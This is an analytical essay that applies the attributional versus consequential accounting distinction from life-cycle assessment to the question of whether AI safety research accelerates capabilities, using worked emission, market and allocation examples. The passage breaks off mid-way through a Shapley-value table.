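# Attributional and consequential accounting for judging whether AI safety research speeds up capabilities

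## Two ways of accounting for effects, and the dispute over safety research

Attributional and consequential accounting are two methods of measuring an activity's effect. An attributional account starts from an existing total, such as last year's carbon emissions, and divides it among activities by a stated rule. A consequential account starts from a decision and estimates how the whole system would differ if someone had decided otherwise. Environmental analysts developed the distinction in the 1990s to assess products. It also helps with a dispute within AI safety over whether research meant to make AI safer has sped up AI capabilities.

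In a typical version of the dispute, a safety team at an AI company develops and publishes a method for getting a language model to follow instructions and behave decently. The company uses it to build a chatbot that people like far more than the previous one, which attracts investors and rivals. Critics conclude that the safety team sped up AI. The team's defenders reply that some other group would have found the method within a year or so, so the team changed very little.

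Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, makes the charge at length. Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, traces a line from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers helped develop, to ChatGPT, whose launch he calls "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI". Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, has put the defence. The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which disputes his view, quotes him as writing that "it also becomes increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". These two claims don't contradict each other. The line from the research to the product can be perfectly real, and a similar product could still have arrived at nearly the same date without it. (Ngo rejects Christiano's claim too, but he needs different evidence to do so.)

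### Where the distinction comes from

Life-cycle assessment, or LCA, adds up the environmental impacts of a product from raw materials through manufacture and use to waste. Ekvall (2020) recalls in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* that, almost from the start, different assessments could contradict each other. Two technical questions caused much of the disagreement. The first was which input data to use. When a factory draws electricity, the assessor could count either the average emissions of the grid or the emissions of whichever power station runs harder to supply it. The second was allocation, which is how to divide the pollution from a single process between two products it makes.

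In the early 1990s, researchers suggested that there were two types of LCA, and by the end of the decade the idea had caught on as a way of settling both debates. Brander, Burrit and Christ (2019) report in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* that the analyst Bo Weidema, an early advocate, complained in 1993 that none of the published guidance took proper account of markets. He wanted assessments to reflect what would happen if people acted on them. The names "attributional" and "consequential" emerged from an international workshop in 2001. Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022) recall in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* that the distinction was "somewhat of a revelation" for many in the field, but it settled less than people hoped, and researchers still disagree about when each type is appropriate.

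Ekvall prefers the definitions that Göran Finnveden and co-authors gave in a 2009 review. Attributional LCA is meant to describe the physical flows that matter for the environment, such as fuel going in and emissions coming out, across a product's life cycle and each part of it. Consequential LCA is meant to describe how such flows "will change in response to possible decisions". The United Nations Environment Programme and the Society of Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry (UNEP/SETAC) published plainer definitions in 2011, which the National Academies' *Fundamentals of Life-Cycle Assessment* (2022) summarizes. By these definitions, the attributional approach estimates the portion of global burdens that can be associated with a product, and the consequential approach estimates the burdens that occur, directly or indirectly, as a consequence of a decision.

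UNEP/SETAC's more formal wording adds that an attributional model links and partitions processes "according to a normative rule". That small phrase matters a lot. Nothing in nature fixes the division, so somebody has to choose the rule and defend it. A consequential account needs a baseline instead, meaning the world without the decision. Brander (2025) writes it as a subtraction:

change caused by the intervention = intervention scenario − baseline scenario

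*Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Schaubroeck et al., 2021) describes the result of a consequential assessment as the difference between two plausible worlds, one with the decision and one without it. Only one of those worlds ever exists, so the other has to come from a model or an argument, and this step introduces most of the uncertainty.

### A plant that makes heat and electricity

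Ekvall's main example is a Swedish plant that burns fuel to produce district heating and electricity together. He gives no figures. Schaubroeck and colleagues use a similar plant, which yields 0.5 megajoules (MJ) of electricity with every 1 MJ of heat, and those proportions are handy for working the example through. Suppose that making this bundle releases 120 grams of carbon dioxide. (This and the other emission figures and prices in the example are invented.)

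An attributional account splits the 120 grams between the two products. If it splits them by energy content, heat gets two thirds, or 80 grams, because it makes up 1 of the 1.5 MJ, and electricity gets 40. Suppose instead that it splits them by economic value, and that a megajoule of electricity sells for three times as much as a megajoule of heat. The heat then earns 1 unit of money and the electricity 1.5, so heat gets 48 grams and electricity 72. Both splits add up to 120 grams, and no measurement at the plant could show that either is wrong.

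The consequential account measures how total emissions change when, for example, a household joins the heating network and demands one more megajoule of heat. The plant can't produce that heat without also producing electricity, so it burns enough fuel for both and releases the full 120 grams. But the extra 0.5 MJ of electricity goes to the grid, so another power station produces that much less, and its avoided emissions are subtracted. If that station burns coal and emits 250 grams per megajoule, the saving is 125 grams, and the household's decision *lowers* total emissions by 5 grams. If it burns gas and emits 110 grams per megajoule, the saving is 55 grams, and total emissions rise by 65. If the displaced electricity came from wind, there is almost nothing to subtract, and total emissions rise by close to 120 grams.

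So an assessor could assign the same megajoule of heat 80, 48, minus 5, 65 or 120 grams. The first two figures differ because of a choice of rule, while the other three differ because of a fact about the electricity grid that the assessor could try to find out.

This also assumes that demand for heat drives the plant. If the operator instead runs it for the electricity and throws away spare heat, then under Ekvall's treatment of by-products, an extra megajoule of heating only reduces the amount thrown away. The consequential figure falls to roughly zero, while an attributional account by energy content still assigns the heat its 80 grams.

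Research can also have co-products. One paper may yield both an insight about safety and a gain in capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do as distinct from how safely they do it. Asking whether the gain depended on the safety work or would have happened anyway is much like asking what drives the plant's output.

### Average, marginal and incremental data

The old debate over input data comes down to arithmetic, and Brander and colleagues supply a small imaginary market that shows it. Four producers make the same kind of good. Buyers take 45 units in all:

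| Producer | Units made | Emissions per unit (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 45 | | 315 |

Average data are the total divided by the output, which here is 315 over 45, or 7 kilograms per unit. Marginal data describe the effect of one unit more or less. D is the producer that adjusts when demand shifts, so the marginal figure is 10 kilograms. It is still 10 for a buyer who insists on A, the cleanest producer, because A already runs at full capacity and any unit this buyer takes from A leaves someone else to buy from D.

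Incremental data cover changes too large for the marginal figure to apply. Ekvall's example is a future fleet of electric cars large enough to alter the power system that charges it. In the imaginary market, a 20-unit fall in demand would idle all of D and, if C cuts back next, ten units of C. That would save 160 kilograms, or 8 per unit. Shutting the entire market would save 315 kilograms, or 7 per unit, which is the average. Ekvall notes that the incremental figure also matches the average for any decision-maker who can close a whole production system.

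The averages are also additive, since 45 units at 7 kilograms each give the actual total of 315 kilograms. The marginal figure is not, because 45 units at 10 kilograms each would come to 450, more than was actually emitted. Even attributional accounts have to be added with care. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the same diesel fuel would appear in separate assessments of diesel, a truck, and a waste-collection system that uses the truck. They also warn against treating "average" and "attributional" as synonyms, because the two don't always match in practice.

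For research, the marginal question is whether one more person should join a safety team. The incremental question is whether the team, or the field, should have existed at all, and multiplying the answer for one researcher by the number of researchers won't settle it. Estimates of the effects of small changes are also unlikely to be precise. Ekvall writes that the actual effects of small changes in energy demand "are and will remain basically unknown", and the data on energy demand are far better than any available for research.

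### The research in dispute

RLHF is one of the three kinds of safety work that come up most often. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers they would rate highly. Training then pushes the first model towards answers the second model scores highly. Ngo reports that RLHF's early proponents justified it as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. But it also makes a chatbot much more useful to paying customers.

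Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained network, and how they change as it runs, to find out how it produces its outputs. They hope to catch problems, such as deception, that can't be seen from the outputs alone. Understanding networks better may also help engineers build more capable ones.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, especially things that could be dangerous, like breaking into computers or carrying out long tasks without supervision. Companies and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Developers can also use the same tests as targets when improving their models.

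*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a simple model of why speeding up capabilities would matter. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most capable system it has built, and a "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely. A developer runs into trouble when its frontier passes its safety range. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level before the next ones replace them, so they have less time to extend the safety range. When a piece of work speeds up capabilities by a few weeks, researchers lose a few weeks of work at some level, unless that piece of work also extended the safety range by more than those weeks would have.

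Some researchers have questioned whether a speed-up is harmful on balance, arguing that early progress uses up easy gains that would otherwise arrive later in a rush. Ngo thinks that argument looks weaker now than it once did, but even he declines to say with confidence that accelerating capabilities has been bad for the world.

Safety researchers have worried for years that their work may speed up capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a checklist that asks authors whether their safety work has "capabilities externalities", meaning that it increases capabilities as a side effect. A yes counts as some evidence against the work, but not decisive evidence. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on making AI systems more transparent, fills in a checklist of this kind and names an indirect risk that people may become less concerned about deceptive AI, leading developers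 or countries to race harder. An account that followed only code and citations from the paper to later products would miss that effect. A consequential account should include it, if anyone could estimate it.

### Which question each phrase answers

Nobody appears to have published work applying the two life-cycle terms to AI safety research, so the mapping in the table is this report's own. People in the dispute use ordinary phrases instead.

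| Phrase | Question it answers | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "downstream of" | Does a line of ideas, code or people connect the research to the product? | A history of who used what. This is the first step of an attributional account and gives no share yet. |
| "responsible for" | How much of the credit or blame belongs to the researchers? | An allocation rule, for an attributional account. |
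| "would have happened anyway" | What would differ if the researchers had done something else? | A baseline, including how long a replacement would have taken, for a consequential account. |
| "contributed to" | Either of the last two | A choice between them. |

"Downstream of" is the easiest phrase to read too much into. In the comments under Ngo's post, one reader tells him that part of the attention his writing gets is "downstream of working at DM and OpenAI" (DM is DeepMind). That is surely true, but it leaves open how many readers he would have had without those jobs. The same commenter recalls that in 2023 his research group thought of several ways to make language models more capable and deliberately didn't write them up. The group got roughly no credit for this. An attributional account of AI progress can't include such a decision, because it only divides up what happened, and the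 group contributed by withholding its ideas.

Measuring how much of an effect someone is responsible for requires a rule for dividing the effect among contributors. The rule might use headcount, money, or the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Weidema (2003) says in *Market information in life cycle assessment* that attributional questions deal with "guilt, blame or responsibility" rather than with causes and consequences.

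He also considers a seemingly factual question, what car driving contributes to the state of the environment today. In his view, it has no objective answer as it stands. The person asking must either specify a method for separating car driving from the rest of the economy or ask instead what the world would look like now if nobody had driven cars. The question "How much did safety research contribute to AI progress?" is underspecified in the same way. Ngo's history of RLHF uses both approaches. Most of it follows people, papers and code from one company to the next. It then responds to Christiano's claim that a chatbot trained without RLHF would have had a very similar effect by examining how such models actually performed.

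## Deciding which question the account must answer

People usually ask how much safety research has sped up AI because they want to choose a project, award a grant, blame somebody or keep a total under a limit. These uses call for different accounts, so an assessor should begin by writing down who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

| Who asks | What they want to know | Account they need |
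|---|---|---|
| A researcher choosing a project | What will change if I do this project and not my next-best option? | Consequential |
| A funder considering a grant | What will change if we pay for this, given what the applicants would do without us? | Consequential |
| A critic assigning blame | Whose work led to the present situation, and how much should each of them answer for? | Attributional |
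| A body setting an overall limit | How much does each organisation contribute to the total? | Attributional to divide up the limit, then consequential to check each measure for meeting it |

The critic's case is less simple than the table suggests, because a question about the past can call for either kind of account. A critic who says that safety researchers share the blame for ChatGPT needs an allocation rule, while one who says that the world would be better off if they had never worked on RLHF needs a baseline. Weidema's *Market information in life cycle assessment* has a small grid that crosses past and future with the two kinds of account. The consequential question about the past is "What would have happened if we had or had not done this?", and an attributional question about the future is whom to blame for the way things will become.

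Funders can switch questions without noticing. A funder that lists the papers its grants paid for is keeping an attributional account. If it then uses the list to choose next year's grants, it is making a decision that needs a consequential account. GHG Management Institute's *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (2021) describes the same habit among people who measure greenhouse gases (GHG), who often assume that attributional methods are the only kind and apply them to questions those methods can't answer.

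### Do attributional results mislead?

Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig started a long argument with *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policymakers* (2013). They objected that analysts often present attributional results as if a policy based on them would deliver the benefits in the figures. Suppose that an assessment assigns a biofuel 60 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule and petrol 90 (both figures are invented). Each megajoule of biofuel saves 30 grams only if it replaces exactly one megajoule of petrol and nothing else changes. In practice, cheaper fuel may lead people to drive more, and farmers elsewhere may clear forest to grow the food that the biofuel crops displaced.

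Ekvall notes that an attributional assessment in Norway or Sweden, which burn little fossil fuel for power, can lead to the conclusion that the energy efficiency of household appliances hardly matters. He doubts that a consequential assessment would, because both countries trade power with their neighbours. Electricity that a Swedish household saves can replace electricity from a dirtier plant abroad.

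Several replies followed. Dale and Kim (2014), in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested in the Real World?*, argued that economic models may get the system's response wrong. Brandao, Clift and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment...*, defended using attributional results for purposes such as labelling products and checking whether companies comply with regulations. According to Brander and colleagues, Plevin and colleagues accepted that the models are uncertain but thought decision-makers should know about the uncertainty. If one option turns out well under every plausible scenario and another doesn't, that is a reason to prefer the first. They had also never objected to all attribution, and had allowed it for allocating responsibility for harm.

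Ekvall objects that refining an attributional assessment brings its results closer to an exact answer, while adding another causal link to a consequential one may flip its result from harm to benefit. He concludes that consequential assessments might not point decisions in the right direction more often than attributional ones. Weidema disagrees, arguing in *Market information in life cycle assessment* that analysts can at least estimate the uncertainty in a consequential result, whereas nobody can know the size of the error in an attributional one. Weidema (2016), in *Consequential LCA is not scenario modelling*, also calls it a common misunderstanding that consequential models need forecasts and must therefore be more uncertain.

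Ekvall's problem could easily arise in AI research. An analyst who estimates only the direct speed-up from publishing an interpretability paper might find the paper harmful. It might look beneficial once the analyst adds the engineers it would draw out of capabilities work, and harmful again after adding the investors it would reassure. A more exact attributional figure wouldn't help, because a team can't decide whether to publish from learning that it was responsible for 3.2% of last year's progress. For decisions, Plevin and colleagues have the stronger argument. Under their practical test, a team doesn't need to know whether a rival would have matched its project in a month or in three years if the project is worth doing in both cases.

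### Weidema, Brander and responsibility

Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2018) turned the argument towards social responsibility in *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment*. They argued that responsible decision-makers must always answer for the activities their decisions change, and may choose to answer for other activities in their supply chain. On this view, the consequential account is essential and the attributional one is optional.

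Brander and colleagues disagreed, partly because marginal figures are not additive, meaning that they don't sum to total emissions. Their imaginary market of four producers emits 315 kilograms, but multiplying the 10 kilograms per unit of D, the marginal producer, by all 45 units gives 450. If a regulator capped this market at 320 kilograms, it would be 5 kilograms under the cap, but a regulator who added up marginal figures would believe it was 130 over. Brander and colleagues also mention real schemes that divide a global carbon budget among sectors and then companies, which requires figures that add up to the total. One estimate of that budget, for keeping warming to 2°C, was 550 to 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050.

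The regulator would make the opposite mistake by looking only at attributional figures. Suppose a company buys five units from D, which puts 50 kilograms on its books. It then switches to A, the cleanest producer, and the figure on its books falls to 25. But A was already at full capacity, so other buyers lose those five units and get them from D, and the market still emits 315 kilograms. If the company had bought from A all along and then bought five fewer units, the figure on its books would have fallen by only 25 kilograms, while the market's emissions would have fallen by 50.

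Finnveden and colleagues point out that attributional results add up to the true total only if someone has fixed which products count, where each assessment stops and how to allocate shared processes. A company can do this for everything it sells, but nobody has done it for AI research.

Brander and colleagues' other objection concerns where responsibility starts. People always have countless options, and failing to take one of them also has consequences. No one could answer for every consequence they could have prevented. Some responsibilities also come with a role rather than a particular decision, like a parent's for a child. Brander and colleagues discuss a food company that sells wild fish caught by bottom trawling, which damages the seabed. If other firms would buy the fish anyway, the company's purchases may change nothing, yet most people would feel that it had some responsibility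 for the trawling. A rule such as "everything in our physical supply chain" gives the company a manageable list of responsibilities that includes the trawling.

They propose using both accounts in sequence, which they call coupled accounting. First, the company draws up an attributional account, finds the trawling in it, and sets a target such as halving the damage within two years. It then checks the consequences of each way of meeting the target. Switching to farmed fish would cut the trawling in its attributional account to zero, but other companies would probably buy the cheaper wild fish, and the trawlers would carry on as before. So the company works with the trawler operator to fit gear that does less damage.

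A safety organisation could go through the same two steps. Its attributional account might list a training method it published that companies now use to build more capable models. Dropping that line of work would keep further entries off the list. But if the consequential check suggests that a company lab would publish the next version within two months anyway, stopping would achieve very little. The organisation might do better to stay involved and persuade the lab to hold back the most useful code.

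Weidema and colleagues answer the additivity point by arguing that several parties can each take full responsibility for the same thing, so responsibility needn't add up the way mass does. Brander and colleagues reply that greenhouse-gas accounting already allows for this. A power company counts its chimneys' emissions under "scope 1", and its customers count the same emissions under "scope 2", for purchased energy. Both can take responsibility for them, and the total is still correct if it includes only scope 1. A paper's author, the author's employer and the funder could likewise all accept responsibility for the paper, provided that the total includes it only once.

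Coupled accounting is less able to handle a problem that Ekvall raised. An organisation may have to choose between an action that would reduce the impacts on its own list and one that would leave the list unchanged but reduce total impacts by more. Brander and colleagues suggest reporting the result both with and without the benefit outside the list, which would encourage the second action without requiring it. That seems too weak. If a safety team can spend a month either trimming the capability gains from its own papers or helping a rival lab keep a dangerous method secret, and helping the rival would do more good, the team should help the rival.

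Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2019) then complained, in *Social responsibility is always consequential*, that Brander's side had not directly challenged their central conclusion. Brander's side replied, in *Attributional and consequential methods are both necessary for managing responsibility* (2019), that managing responsibility includes deciding its scope and setting targets as well as choosing actions. The two sides were by then closer than these titles suggest, since Brander and colleagues had already written that, for decisions about actions, "only consequential methods are conceptually appropriate". Both would therefore give the same advice to a researcher choosing a project or a funder weighing a grant. They disagree about whether the critic and the limit-setter are doing something necessary.

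### How research resembles the market, and where it doesn't

Brander's market example applies fairly well to anything in research that people can use up, such as researchers' time or computing chips. Suppose a funder will pay only for work at the safety group whose papers do least for capabilities. If that group can't grow, its other sponsors have to take their projects elsewhere, perhaps to a group whose work contributes much more to capabilities. The funder has then caused the second group to expand without giving it any money, just as a buyer of A causes D to expand. An attributional account would still record the grant as funding for research that does very little for capabilities.

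Any number of companies can use the same published training method, whereas a unit of electricity can be used only once. Nobody has to produce the method again for each new user, so there is no capacity limit and no displaced buyer looking for a substitute. The closest equivalent to the marginal producer is whoever would have found the idea next, and the quantity that changes is the date the idea becomes available. Estimates for research therefore use a replacement delay, which is how much later someone else would have produced the same result. Lower demand also doesn't reverse publication, though it does reduce the fuel a power station burns.

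The gap between the summed marginal figures and the total is also a bigger problem for ideas. In the market, the sum exceeds the total because D is dirtier than average, and anyone who knows the producers can work out by how much. With research, the sum can be too high or too low. Suppose one team publishes a method in January, a second would have published it in February, and nobody else would have found it for two years. Removing only the first team would have delayed the method by a month, and removing only the second would not have delayed it at all. Their separate effects add up to one month, even though removing both teams would have delayed the method by two years.

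Now suppose that a product needs a training method from one team and a collection of human ratings from another, and that replacing either would take a year. Removing one team would delay the product by a year, and so would removing both, if others could do the two jobs at the same time. The separate effects add up to two years, twice the joint effect. A body that wanted to limit the total speed-up from AI research couldn't do it by adding the estimates for individual papers, and it wouldn't know in advance whether the sum was too high or too low.

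### Duties and outcomes

Some of the disagreement may be moral. Ekvall, Tillman and Molander (2005), in *Normative ethics and methodology for life cycle assessment*, connected attributional and consequential assessment with different theories of what makes an action good. Their example was a conference site with hydropower produced nearby. Hydropower is hard to expand in Europe, so if the site uses more of it, other customers may have to use less. An attributional account can still credit the site with clean electricity, but a consequential account gives it no credit unless total hydropower grows. Ekvall and colleagues didn't favour either kind. They thought that decisions based on attributional accounts could have bad environmental consequences, and that consequential accounts could seem unfair and could leave the system as a whole worse organised than it might be.

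Brander and colleagues develop the parallel between these accounting methods and two kinds of ethics. In duty-based ethics (deontology), an action is right if it follows the correct rule. In outcome-based ethics (consequentialism), it is right if it has the best results for everyone. Similarly, an attributional account depends on a "normative rule", and a consequential account depends on results. The parallel fits some familiar disagreements in AI. A researcher may refuse a job making models more capable because taking part would be wrong. A friend may point out that an equally good engineer will take the job next week, so refusing achieves nothing. They can disagree about the job even if they accept all the same facts.

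But the parallel is loose, because moral rules tell people what they may or must do and attributional rules don't. Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means, which Brander and colleagues use as their example, forbids a great deal, but no one does wrong by allocating a heat-and-power plant's emissions by price instead of energy content. Schaubroeck (2023), in *Relevance of attributional and consequential life cycle assessment for society*, adds that society has never accepted the attributional rules as ethical ones. Nearly every country has signed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and nothing comparable exists for the principle that footprints should sum to the world total. He asks why a shopper should care about mining that happened years before the purchase and that the purchase can't affect. He also finds attributional accounts partly consequential, since they follow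 real physical processes for much of the way.

An attributional account could still matter to someone who thinks they have a duty to stay out of harmful activities, because it shows which activities their work is part of. They need to decide how far that duty extends. Weidema thought "being associated with" something had little meaning beyond a few steps along a supply chain. Research chains get long quickly, running from a paper to a company that uses it, then to a product, and then to rivals whose investors noticed the product.

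A person's moral outlook doesn't settle which account to use, either. Someone with a strict duty not to cause serious harm has to estimate consequences to find out whether an action would cause it. A government that cares only about outcomes might still give each company a fixed quota, calculated attributionally, because quotas are easy to check and companies would comply. The table at the start of the section sorts people by what they intend to do, which is a better guide than their moral outlook.

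### A specification to fill in first

Even the intended use can be ambiguous. Finnveden and colleagues cite environmental labels, which some researchers consider a typical use of attributional assessment because a label describes a product. Others say that labels exist to influence what people buy and should show the consequences of buying. Weidema, Simas and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance of attributional and consequential information for environmental product labelling*, observe that the literature generally favours consequential information for labels, while every labelling scheme in use is attributional. They also examined whether a label with both kinds of figure would help. A ranking of AI labs by their share of capability progress would raise the same difficulty if somebody used it to decide where to work.

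The remedy is to put the choice in writing. Weidema (2018), in *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044*, records draft additions to the main international standard for life-cycle assessment that would have required analysts to declare which approach they were taking. The wording was still undecided on whether they also had to justify it from the study's goal, and progress on the draft stopped after a 2018 meeting in Berlin. For a consequential account of AI research, the declaration can be five short entries, illustrated here with an invented team that has developed a new training method.

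| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The options open to a named person or group | The team publishes the method in March, or shares it only within its company |
| Baseline | What everyone does if the decision goes the other way | The company uses the method privately, and two other labs go on working on the same problem |
| Size of the change | One paper, one team or the whole field | One paper |
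| Outcome | Something measurable, with its unit | How many days sooner any public model reaches a set score on a named test, with safety gains recorded separately |
| Period | A start and an end | Three years from March |

The baseline in the example is a world in which the method exists and the company already uses it. An analyst who chose "the method is never invented" as the baseline would be evaluating a different choice, the team's earlier decision to start the project.

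Judging one paper calls for marginal data, while judging a whole team or field calls for incremental data because the change is larger. A small change may still have an effect. Ekvall considers the lighting in a single house, which will almost certainly never cause anyone to build a power station. But it has a tiny chance of tipping the decision, and the effect would then be enormous. Multiplying the chance by the effect gives an expected value proportional to the electricity the lights use. Similarly, a paper with a 1 in 100 chance of bringing a product forward by 100 days has an expected speed-up of one day, even though the most likely speed-up is zero.

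The period an account covers has no natural end. Ekvall reports that in models of the energy system the effects of a change never quite end, because power stations built in response to it must themselves be replaced one day. Far enough ahead, the effects are too uncertain to be worth modelling, so the analyst has to pick a cut-off. A very short period is risky because changes in how much capacity people build usually matter more than changes in how heavily they use existing capacity. A research grant may do little in its first year except move a few people between projects, but within five years it may have paid to train a dozen more. If a project looks good over one year and bad over five, the analyst should report both results.

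A critic or someone setting a limit has to fill in other entries: the total to be divided, the period it covers, who counts as a contributor, and the rule for dividing the total among them.

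## Dividing up the credit and blame for capability progress

Drawing up an attributional account of AI progress involves defining the total, listing the contributors, deciding how far back to trace the indirect ones, dealing with co-products, choosing an allocation rule, and checking that the shares add up. Almost every step involves a choice, and a different choice can make a group's share several times larger or smaller.

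Suppose a safety team publishes a training method, and a company uses it to build a model that reaches a set score on a test 12 weeks earlier than if neither had done its part. Whoever does the accounting has to divide those 12 weeks between the team and the company.

### Defining the total

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a measured total. It used over 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how much computing a developer needed to reach a fixed level of skill at predicting text. The amount halved about every eight months. At that rate, a method that cuts the computing needed by about a fifth is equivalent to 12 weeks of algorithmic progress. The paper then divided the improvement in performance between scale, meaning larger models and more data, and better algorithms. Scale accounted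 for 60 to 95% and algorithms for 5 to 40%. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had earlier done the same for image recognition, where the share for algorithms was mostly between 25 and 70%.

The ranges are wide partly because the result depends on where the account begins. For the improvement up to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, algorithms get 19% of the credit if the account starts from a 2012 model, 11% from a 2016 model and 7% from a 2018 model. None of these figures is wrong, so someone could make algorithm researchers look more important by starting from the 2012 model.

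The total also leaves out whatever developers do to a model after its initial training. RLHF is part of that later stage, so under this definition the people who developed RLHF get no share of the credit or blame, however much it improved the products.

The share of progress credited to particular innovations also depends on the scale of measurement. Ho and colleagues' trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild that figure from individual innovations and could account for a factor of 3,360. That is 81% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, but 15% on an ordinary scale. The logarithmic scale makes more sense for gains that multiply, but analysts have to say which scale they used.

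Gundlach and colleagues also found that the value of an innovation can depend on how much computing the developer has. Switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer used in modern language models cut the computing needed by a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. As a result, progress can look exponential when measured against one old algorithm and nonexistent against another.

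### Contributors and cut-offs

Listing the contributors is difficult. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, credits Google DeepMind with 42 safety papers if each paper counts only for the organisation that led the work, and 107 if it counts for every author's employer. The analysis also found a known safety organisation or funder behind only 150 of the 954 safety papers it could check for 2026. An account that lists only those organisations and funders as "the safety community" will miss most of the papers.

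The analyst also has to stop counting indirect contributors somewhere. The safety team built on earlier papers, whose authors had teachers and funders, and somebody founded the laboratory where they worked. Dropping everyone below a minimum share can exclude much of the total. If 200 earlier papers each have a 0.2% share, a 1% threshold removes all of them, or 40% of the total.

Life-cycle analysts call this a truncation error. Finnveden and colleagues explain that one remedy is to fill the gaps with data from input-output tables, which cover a whole economy but lump many products together. The equivalent for research would be to start from all spending on AI and work downwards. That would include everyone, but it might not separate an interpretability group's share from that of engineers at the same organization.

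The cut-off approach to recycling in life-cycle analysis suggests another place to stop tracing credit and blame. Under this approach, recycled material brings no environmental burden into its next product. Applied to research, the rule would give the inventors of a published method a share of the credit or blame for the first system that used it, but not for later ones. A critic who traces ChatGPT back to early RLHF papers needs the opposite rule, under which inventors keep a share each time their method is reused. I doubt that either rule would satisfy both sides.

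### Splitting co-products

The safety team's method makes models both better behaved and more useful. If ten people worked on it for a year and the allocation rule goes by headcount, the analyst must decide whether to count all ten towards the capability gain or only some of them.

As with the heat-and-power plant, the split can be physical or economic. *Archetypes of Goal and Scope Definitions for Consistent Allocation in LCA* (2020) describes a process that the chemical company Solvay once used to recycle powder from fluorescent lamps. For every 2.2 kg of glass, Solvay recovered 1 kg of the rare earth metal yttrium and 0.5 kg of other rare earths. Splitting the emissions by mass assigns 59% to the glass and 27% to the yttrium. But Solvay ran the process while rare earth prices were booming, and presumably nobody would build such a plant for the glass. Splitting the emissions by revenue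 would assign most of them to the metals.

A physical split of research might use working hours. That works if some of the ten people studied safety while others made the model more useful, but not if the same experiments did both. An economic split uses the price each result would fetch. If the company would have paid $9 million for the capability gain and a safety funder $1 million for the safety gain, nine of the ten people count towards capabilities. These prices suggest that the capability gain was the main product, even if the team sees it as a by-product, like Solvay's glass. Awkwardly, the economic split also increases the team's share of the blame when AI companies get richer, even if its work hasn't changed.

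The analyst can also assess both products together instead of splitting them. Life-cycle analysts call this system expansion, and Finnveden and colleagues see no reason to forbid it in attributional work. The analyst would then report that ten people produced a safety method and contributed to a 12-week gain. That describes the team fairly, but it won't help a critic who needs a figure for capabilities alone.

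### Four allocation rules

Suppose the analyst counts everyone in full. The safety team had 10 people and spent $5 million, while the company had 90 people and spent $195 million. The model's technical report cites 50 papers, 20 by the safety team and 30 by the company.

| Rule | Safety team's share of the 12 weeks | What it assumes | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1.2 | Everyone's work mattered equally | Move staff to a contractor |
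| Spending | 0.3 | Money measures contribution | Charge computing costs to another project |
| Citations | 4.8 | Authors cite what they used, in proportion to its use | Cite friends, or publish no references |
| Shapley value | 6, if both are indispensable | Someone knows what every combination of contributors would have achieved | Split into several indispensable units, or point to rivals who could have done the work |

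People will push for a larger share of credit and a smaller share of blame. A rule that divides shares by spending favors small theory groups when it is used for blame, and companies with large computing bills when it is used for credit.

Citations partly reflect who is well known, though they look like the most objective measure because anyone can count them. ETO's *AI safety*, a set of publication statistics from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 326 safety articles with a Microsoft author from 2019 to 2024 and 340 with an author from the Technical University of Munich. The Microsoft articles average 99.7 citations each, and the Munich articles average 27.5. Counting papers would give the two about equal shares, while counting citations would give Microsoft more than three times Munich's share. Some of that gap may reflect better or more useful papers. *Big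 Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers are more insular and favour recent work more, so counting citations would give too little weight to older research and outsiders.

### The Shapley value

To calculate Shapley values, imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and credit each with whatever the gain rises by when it joins. The result depends on the order, so take the average over every possible order. For a set N of n contributors, the share of contributor i is

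φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S without i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the gain S would achieve alone. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the second bracket is what i then adds.

The essay *Shapley values* recommends the formula for judging charitable work and lists the properties that uniquely determine it. The shares sum to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor that never adds anything gets nothing. Each contributor's shares of two separate gains also add up to its share of the two gains combined.

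In the simplest version of the example, neither the safety team nor the company achieves anything alone, but together they gain 12 weeks. Whichever joins second adds all 12 weeks, so each averages 6 across the two possible orders. But removing either one loses all 12 weeks, so their separate counterfactual effects sum to 24, twice the actual gain.

Now suppose that a rival could supply the same method. The company is still indispensable, but it needs only one of the two suppliers.

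| Order of joining | Safety team adds | Rival adds | Company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, rival, company | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Team, company, rival | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Rival, team, company | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Rival, company, team | 0 | 0 | 12 |
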